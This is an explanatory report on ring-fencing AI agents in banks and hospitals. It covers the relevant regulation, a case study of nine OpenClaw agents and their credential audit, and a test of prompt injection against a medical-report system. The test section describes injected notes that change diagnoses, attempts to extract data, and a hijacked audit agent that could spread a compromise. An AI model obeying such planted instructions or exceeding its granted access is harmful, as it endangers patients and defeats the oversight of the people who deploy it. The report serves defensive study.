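An invoice agent that runs under a finance manager's login would be hard to reconcile with the duties on identification and shared accounts. An agent that both reads invoices and releases payments may also break the rule about combinations of access rights. But a firm could technically comply with that rule by splitting the rights between two agents that can still send each other any text, so the rule needs to be paired with limits on their messages.

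Another reason periodic reviews are a weak control over agents is that they come far too late to stop a hijacked agent, although a six-monthly check may find access that an agent no longer needs. Firms that want a credential to expire after each task have to go beyond the minimum.

DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. The first notification is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A further report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one normally a month after that. The duty can apply when an agent does serious damage without an attacker, because it depends on the incident's effects. A firm whose logs can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's will struggle to explain the incident by these deadlines.

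A bank that uses another company's AI model remains fully responsible for complying with the act. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs audit rights and a tested plan for leaving the supplier. For a payments agent, the exit plan and the plan for cutting off the agent after a compromise could use the same fallback. Contracts offer little protection against a poisoned open-source package such as LiteLLM, since the bank may have no contract with the package's developers. The technical standards therefore require firms to track the open-source libraries behind critical or important functions.

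US requirements are spread over more texts. Federal standards for protecting customer information require banks to consider access controls, separation of duties and monitoring, and to adopt the measures that suit their risks. New York's cybersecurity regulation is more specific, and the firms it covers must limit users' access to what their jobs require and review that access at least once a year. Under a separate federal rule, a bank must notify its supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred.

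Securities law contains the clearest precedent for limits enforced outside an automated system. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. After Knight Capital's losses in 2012, the commission found that the firm had breached this rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. Among other failings, Knight had no adequate check on orders just before they reached the market, such as comparing the orders that entered its routing system with those that left it.

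In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once and must know which algorithm and which trader are responsible for each order. An AI agent that trades this way would fall under these rules, but one that pays invoices or changes customers' addresses would not. Banks therefore still decide the exact size of a cap for most of their agents.

### Guidance and supervisors' questions

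FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, discusses AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, that their many steps can be hard to trace, and that they may disclose sensitive data. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict agents' actions.

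The report creates no new legal requirements, so a broker doesn't break a rule merely by choosing another approach. But FINRA's existing supervision rule still binds brokers, whatever technology they use. If a hijacked agent placed trades for customers and the broker had no way to notice, the broker could face action for poor supervision. FINRA's suggestions are broad, and a broker could follow them without giving each agent its own identity.

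The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, has even less direct power over a bank. Its 2026 sound practices can influence what national supervisors expect, but banks must follow them only if those supervisors or legislators adopt them. The same applies to the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so US banks can depart from it without necessarily breaking any law.

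US supervisors can also ask about agents when they examine a bank. HashiCorp describes questions of this kind, such as who approved an action and on what authority. These questions don't create a general rule, but examiners can require the bank to correct weaknesses that its answers reveal.

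## What do healthcare organisations do, and what does patient-privacy law require?

Banks have published principles for isolating agents but few details about particular agents. Two accounts from healthcare, both from 2026, give more detail. One describes nine agents inside a health technology company, and the other reports attacks on a report-writing system before and after a redesign.

It is less clear how many hospitals take such precautions. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials by the security company Imprivata. Of their organisations, 28% had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing new uses. Security teams can't ring-fence agents they don't know about, and 72% of respondents said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. That figure includes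 ordinary AI tools, so it doesn't show that most agents are unapproved. Imprivata also sells access-control products, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

In 2024, an automated note-taker made by the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The note-taker worked as designed, and no attacker was involved in the breach.

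### Nine agents at a health technology company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine OpenClaw agents at a company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. At first the agents' machines had no firewall and the agents could run any command, much like those in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti sets out four layers of protection:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the operating system of its server.
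- A credential proxy holds the agent's keys and limits the rate, size and destination of its requests.
- An egress allowlist for each type of agent blocks and logs connections to any other address.
- Prompt rules tell the model whom to trust. The software labels each message with its sender's identity and marks outside text as untrusted, and five standing instructions tell the agent, for example, not to treat quoted text as a command.

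Maiti calls the prompt rules the most brittle layer, because only they depend on the model's obedience.

The sandbox slows the agents only slightly. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading a file from start to finish takes about 20% to 40% longer, but the agents rarely have to wait for files. Maiti gives no speed figures for the other layers.

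The abstract presents the whole design as deployed and reports results from 90 days of use, but the body lists the four-layer version as a migration target. The paper's dated milestones span 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026. By 9 March the standard machine had a firewall, a log of outgoing connections and a filter on web addresses, but no sandbox, credential proxy or allowlist for each agent. Only the standing instructions, which are part of the weakest layer, were in place on all nine agents.

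An audit on 11 March found four high-severity problems on three machines. On one machine, an agent's start-up settings contained 12 keys, including one for the company's code repositories and others for Amazon's AI service. On that machine and a second one, every account could read the file that held the agent's credentials. The third machine had another exposed Amazon key. The remaining six machines had no findings above low severity.

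The company fixed all four problems the same day but left four other medium-severity problems open, including tokens in working folders. The repair removed the keys from the settings files and saved backups of those files. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. If the company didn't replace them, anyone who had already copied a key could still use it.

Maiti also compares the design with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven, but claims in the text that it gives direct protection in nine and partial protection in a tenth. One of the nine involves agents helping each other, which needs no defence, so the design addresses eight harmful cases directly and one in part. Maiti matches each case to a layer that should stop it, but nobody repeated the attacks against the finished design.

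Some of the matches are doubtful. Maiti relies on the allowlist and the untrusted labels to prevent another disclosure like that of the 124 email records, but an agent can disclose records through a channel it is allowed to use. The allowlist for operations agents includes the messaging service Telegram, and a network rule that permits messages to the company's Telegram chat also permits messages to an attacker's. The paper rates database access as a critical risk, yet none of the four layers limits which patients' records a query can return. A token tied to one patient would impose that limit.

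Maiti works for the company and runs a security firm, which gives Maiti an interest in presenting the design as complete. The audit is better evidence than the claims of coverage because it records mistakes the company made. Simple checks of files and permissions found exposed credentials on a third of the company's machines.

### The auditor that can reach every machine

An OpenClaw agent called Tony carried out the audit. Tony can log in to all nine machines, search their files for exposed keys, compare their settings and make repairs. It can also change some of the company's audit-log settings. An attacker who hijacked Tony would gain all this access, which makes Tony the most valuable target in the fleet.

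Tony also has to read files that other agents can write. A hijacked agent could leave an instruction in its working folder for Tony to read. If Tony followed it, the compromise could spread from one machine to all nine, even if the nine agents had no connection to one another.

The company restricts Tony's account to managing the fleet, and Google's cloud service records the account's administrative actions in a log that Tony can't change or delete. The log would help investigators after an attack but wouldn't stop one. Maiti acknowledges that the problem remains, and suggests replacing the agent with a conventional scanner or using separate systems for scanning and repairs.

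A conventional scanner would be enough for most of this work. Fixed rules can detect whether a file is readable by every account or contains something formatted like a key. Each machine could run its own scanner and report the results in fixed fields, so no central program would need to log in to every machine. A model could still help staff interpret the results without access to any of the machines.

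### Dividing the work of a medical report

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested a redesigned application by attacking it. The application writes a report on a hospital visit from the patient's details and the clinical notes, plus a chest X-ray if Covid-19 is suspected. Kearns invented the patients and took the X-rays from a research collection.

In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. The software built the model's instructions from copies of the data stored on the user's side, so a signed-in user could alter them on their way to the server. All requests also shared one conversation, which an attacker could use to retrieve another patient's report.

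The new design divides the work among four agents:

- The router decides which agents a request needs and sees no patient data.
- The search agent finds the patient's record and passes on the details the others need.
- The X-ray agent looks for similar X-rays and runs Covid-Net, a conventional image classifier. It doesn't see the patient's demographic details.
- The document agent writes the report.

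The server now assembles the instructions, and each agent starts with no memory of earlier requests. A fixed list determines which tools each agent may call. A filter checks the clinical notes for text that resembles known attacks.

Kearns tested both designs in May and June 2026 with five small models, three from OpenAI plus Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. He tried 20 attacks for each of three routes. Altering the request on its way to the server worked 59% of the time against the original design. The new design closes this route because the server ignores the user's copy. Under the new design, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for instructions hidden in the X-ray library, and from 42% to 25% for instructions in the clinical notes.

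The attacker's aim mattered more than the route:

| Aim of the attack | Attempts on each design | Successes against one agent | Successes after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through clinical notes | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through the X-ray library | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Make an agent use a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
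| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Seven attacks revealed patient records in the original design, and none did in the new one. The three remaining disclosures exposed only the system's instructions, list of tools or processing details. The redesign also stopped seven attempts to misuse tools. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, but the fixed list blocked it.

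Attackers could still change the diagnosis through the notes almost as easily as before. The document agent's job is to read the notes and report a diagnosis, so the attack needs no forbidden tool or record. Two false notes, written as if a physician were specifying the probability of Covid-19, succeeded against every model in both designs. The filter let them through because they read like ordinary clinical notes. It rejected only two of the 20 attacks that used this route, both crude commands to override earlier instructions.

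Kearns suggests that the X-ray library became safer because its text now reaches the document agent only through the X-ray agent's structured output, while the notes did not because they still arrive in full. The application didn't log enough to confirm this, but it fits the finding by Jacob and colleagues that restricting hand-offs to fixed fields keeps instructions out. Clinical notes are hard to reduce to fixed fields because the report depends on their detail.

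As a remedy, Kearns proposes that conventional software copy Covid-Net's result into the report after the model has written it, and flag any sentence that disagrees with that result. The invoice process protects account numbers in the same way. Kearns hasn't tested the idea, and it can protect only facts that have a second source. For example, a blood result is also stored in the laboratory's system, but a doctor's reason for stopping a drug may be recorded only in the note.

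The redesign also raised the share of reports that met all of Kearns's accuracy criteria from 72.5% to 86.5%. Depending on the model, ordinary reports typically took 7 to 22 seconds longer and Covid-19 reports 5 to 72 seconds longer. The cost of a report rose by no more than 20% with four of the five models.

These results can't show how much of the protection came from dividing the work, because Kearns changed many things at once. The filter and the tool list account for at most 12 of the 43 attacks that newly failed. Kearns also ran each attack only once against each model and design, scored the results alone, and grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes. Kearns did not adapt the attacks to the new defences. Still, the contrast between attacks that misuse tools and attacks that change the diagnosis is large, and it follows from how the system works.

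### What HIPAA requires of an agent

The main US law on patient privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Security Rule binds most healthcare providers and health insurers, as well as their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital that sends identifiable records to an outside AI provider generally needs a business associate agreement with that provider.

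The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but it does cover software. Under eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the official text of the technical requirements, an organisation may allow access to electronic patient data only to "persons or software programs" with granted rights. The duties that matter most for agents are these:

| Duty | What the law requires | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit access to people and programs that have been given rights, and identify each user uniquely | Someone must decide what the agent may reach |
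| Emergency access | Have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency | Narrow limits need a safe exception |
| Audit | Record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data | The log should show what the agent read and changed |
| Integrity | Protect records from improper alteration or destruction | Permission to edit needs stronger control than permission to read |
| Authentication | Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | A display name or a claim in a message is not enough |
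| Transmission | Guard patient data sent over a network | Requests to an outside model need protection too |
| Breach notice | Tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach | Investigators must be able to tell whose records the agent exposed |

The rule could permit weak isolation. It requires a unique identifier for each "user", defined as a person or entity, so a lawyer could argue that an agent working under a nurse's login doesn't need its own. The hospital would still struggle to show that its audit controls worked. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation can use a reasonable alternative, or sometimes none, if it documents why the measure doesn't suit its circumstances.

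A separate HIPAA rule requires organisations to notify patients of a breach. It presumes that improper access to unprotected patient data is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data were compromised. If a hijacked agent had access to 50,000 patients' records but opened only 40, the hospital might have to notify all 50,000 patients unless it had a reliable log showing which 40 were affected.

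Another part of HIPAA, the Privacy Rule, limits many uses and disclosures of patient data to the minimum necessary for their purpose. This resembles least privilege, but it doesn't apply when one provider discloses records to another for treatment. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, the health department recently dropped a proposal to also exempt disclosures for care coordination and case management, after commenters persuaded it that the change would damage patients' confidence in the privacy of their records. An insurer's AI agent that coordinates care will therefore still need limits on what it requests.

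### The delayed update and the European rule

The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in December 2024. As MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections* describes it, the proposal would require:

- network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder can't move freely through it
- multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
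- encryption, with few exceptions
- an inventory of technology and a map of how patient data move through it
- a penetration test at least once a year.

It would also remove the distinction between required and addressable measures.

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments, shows why segmentation matters. The attackers used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. HIPAA Journal reports that they took the data of an estimated 192.7 million Americans and that the outage lasted for weeks. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's stolen key could give an intruder the same kind of entry. A second proof of identity would be hard to require of an agent, since software has no phone on which to approve a sign-in. Segmentation would limit an intruder's reach whether the stolen credentials belonged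 to a person or an agent.

None of this is binding yet. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The firm expects the department to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The department's autumn agenda kept the July 2027 date, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026). In November 2026 the department published a major change to the Privacy Rule, but it doesn't change the security requirements. The existing Security Rule remains fully enforceable, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*.

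In the European Union, the main duty comes from Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. Health data are among the categories the regulation protects most strictly. Like HIPAA, the GDPR leaves the choice of technology largely to the organisation. It also requires that systems, by default, use only the data each purpose needs.

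Regulators have penalised excessive access under these principles. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital €400,000, partly because it had 985 active accounts with doctor-level access but only 296 doctors. The same objection would apply to an agent that can open every record because nobody narrowed its role.

The European deadline for reporting a breach is much shorter. An organisation must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Article 32 also includes the availability of data in its definition of security, and requires organisations to be able to restore access promptly after an incident. A hospital that protected its records by making them unavailable to doctors would therefore not meet this requirement.

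### Guidance written for healthcare agents

The most specific advice for the sector is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The council's cybersecurity group brings together almost 500 healthcare organisations and advises the US government. The guide uses "must" for baseline practices, but it is not legally binding.

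The guide addresses several points that the Security Rule leaves open. AI systems must not work under shared human accounts, and the log must name both the system and the person who authorised it. An agent that looks up a patient's medicines should not hold a credential that lets it change orders. Agents must not be able to expand their own access or rewrite their own instructions. The OpenClaw agents in Maiti's study could rewrite their instructions, because these were files they could edit.

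The council also asks organisations to examine how agents behave together. An agent with little access must not be able to gain more by calling another, and messages between agents need the same controls as messages from people. The required controls increase with the risk:

| Risk | Example | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Administrative agent without patient data | A log of actions, a defined set of tools and periodic review |
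| Medium | Operational agent with limited patient data | Human approval to change records, and an access review every quarter |
| High | Agent close to clinical work | Human involvement in clinical actions, live monitoring and yearly attack tests |
| Critical | Agent that directly affects patients | Approval of each consequential action, and drills in containing the agent |

This is more precise than the guidance for US brokers, which suggests topics to consider, but it may be harder to carry out. A nurse who has to approve every consequential action could soon face the consent fatigue that NIST warns about, and the guide doesn't say how many approvals one person can reasonably judge.

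Kearns's results also show a weakness in the tiers. Most of the controls cover actions, such as changing a record or submitting an order. An agent that only drafts reports could fall into a lower tier, even though a false diagnosis in its draft might lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The council separately requires organisations to validate model output that informs clinical decisions, so a hospital needs to apply both parts of the guide.

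Other guidance is less detailed or not yet published. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, directs organisations to the council's guides and to basic measures such as prompt software updates. The Coalition for Health AI (2026), a non-profit, has brought together security chiefs from hospitals and other health organisations to write playbooks on the cyber risks of the most capable models. It plans to release the playbooks at the end of 2026.

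### When narrow access hides something important

An agent with too little access usually causes a delay in a bank, but in a hospital it may produce an incomplete answer that looks complete. Dr Shah's record-summary agent had a token for one patient's observations and appointments. If the patient's allergies are stored elsewhere, the summary will omit them, and Dr Shah may conclude that the patient has none.

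If the hospital gives the agent the whole record, a hijacked agent could expose all of it. A better first step is to define the task with clinicians, who would probably include allergies and current medicines in any summary used for prescribing. Conventional software should also add a line listing the parts of the record that the agent couldn't read, because hidden text could cause the model to leave something out if it wrote the line.

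Even well-designed access limits will sometimes block a clinician who needs a record. For example, an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where no doctor on duty has permission to open their record. Hospitals usually handle this with emergency access, often called "breaking the glass". A clinician signs in, gives a reason and gets the record immediately. The system logs the access and alerts the privacy staff, who check afterwards whether it was justified. HIPAA requires an emergency access procedure but leaves its design to each organisation.

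An agent should not be able to invoke emergency "break-glass" access by itself. An attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter that falsely says the patient is dying, and the agent has no reliable way to check. The council's guide requires human approval before an agent opens records beyond the immediate clinical context. Dr Shah could invoke emergency access under her own name, and the authorisation server could then issue the agent a new token that covers only that patient and expires after a few minutes. This protects other patients, but the agent could still misuse the record she has opened.

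Reviewing emergency access afterwards works only if such access is rare. If the agent's normal limits are so tight that staff use emergency access every day, the privacy team can't examine each case, and an intruder's request will look like all the others. Frequent emergency access is therefore a sign that the hospital should redefine the agent's task.

### When stopping the agent delays treatment

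A hospital may also put patients at risk by disconnecting a compromised agent. A false instruction could make an agent that sorts incoming referrals by urgency hide serious cases, but if the agent stops, all the referrals wait. The council gives an example in which the failure of a triage agent spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. In its guide, the council asks organisations to map such dependencies and plan for several systems failing together.

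The council wants hospitals to be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, hold its pending actions for a person to review, and preserve its state as evidence. It also says that containment must not harm patients. For high-impact actions, more than one person must authorise disabling an agent. This prevents a single mistake or stolen login from shutting down a service, but it could delay the response at night, when few managers are available. A hospital could let one clinician on duty immediately block the agent's changes and outgoing messages, but require a second person's approval to shut down the whole service.

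Staff then need another way to do the work. Hospitals already have downtime procedures for when their record system is unavailable. Staff write orders on paper, consult printed or separately stored lists of medicines and allergies, report urgent test results by phone, and enter everything into the system once it is back. The council asks for a similar written fallback for each AI system in a critical workflow. Staff must be trained in it and rehearse it at least once a year.

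Hospitals designed their paper procedures for outages of hours, not weeks, according to SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare*. In a long outage, clinicians have to make decisions with incomplete information and without the software that warns them about dangerous prescriptions. The council therefore asks organisations to estimate the effect of losing each AI system for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. It also warns that staff who rely on AI for a long time may lose the skill to do a task by hand.

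Ring-fencing makes the fallback easier if it lets the hospital stop the agent without shutting down the record system. Dr Shah would then have to read the record herself, which is slower than reading a summary but much safer than working without the record.

The hospital has to find out which patients the agent affected before putting it back into use. The council recommends identifying the period of exposure and which clinical decisions relied on the agent in that time, then having clinicians determine who needs follow-up. Restoring an altered allergy list from a backup corrects the record, but a patient who has already received the wrong drug may need treatment.
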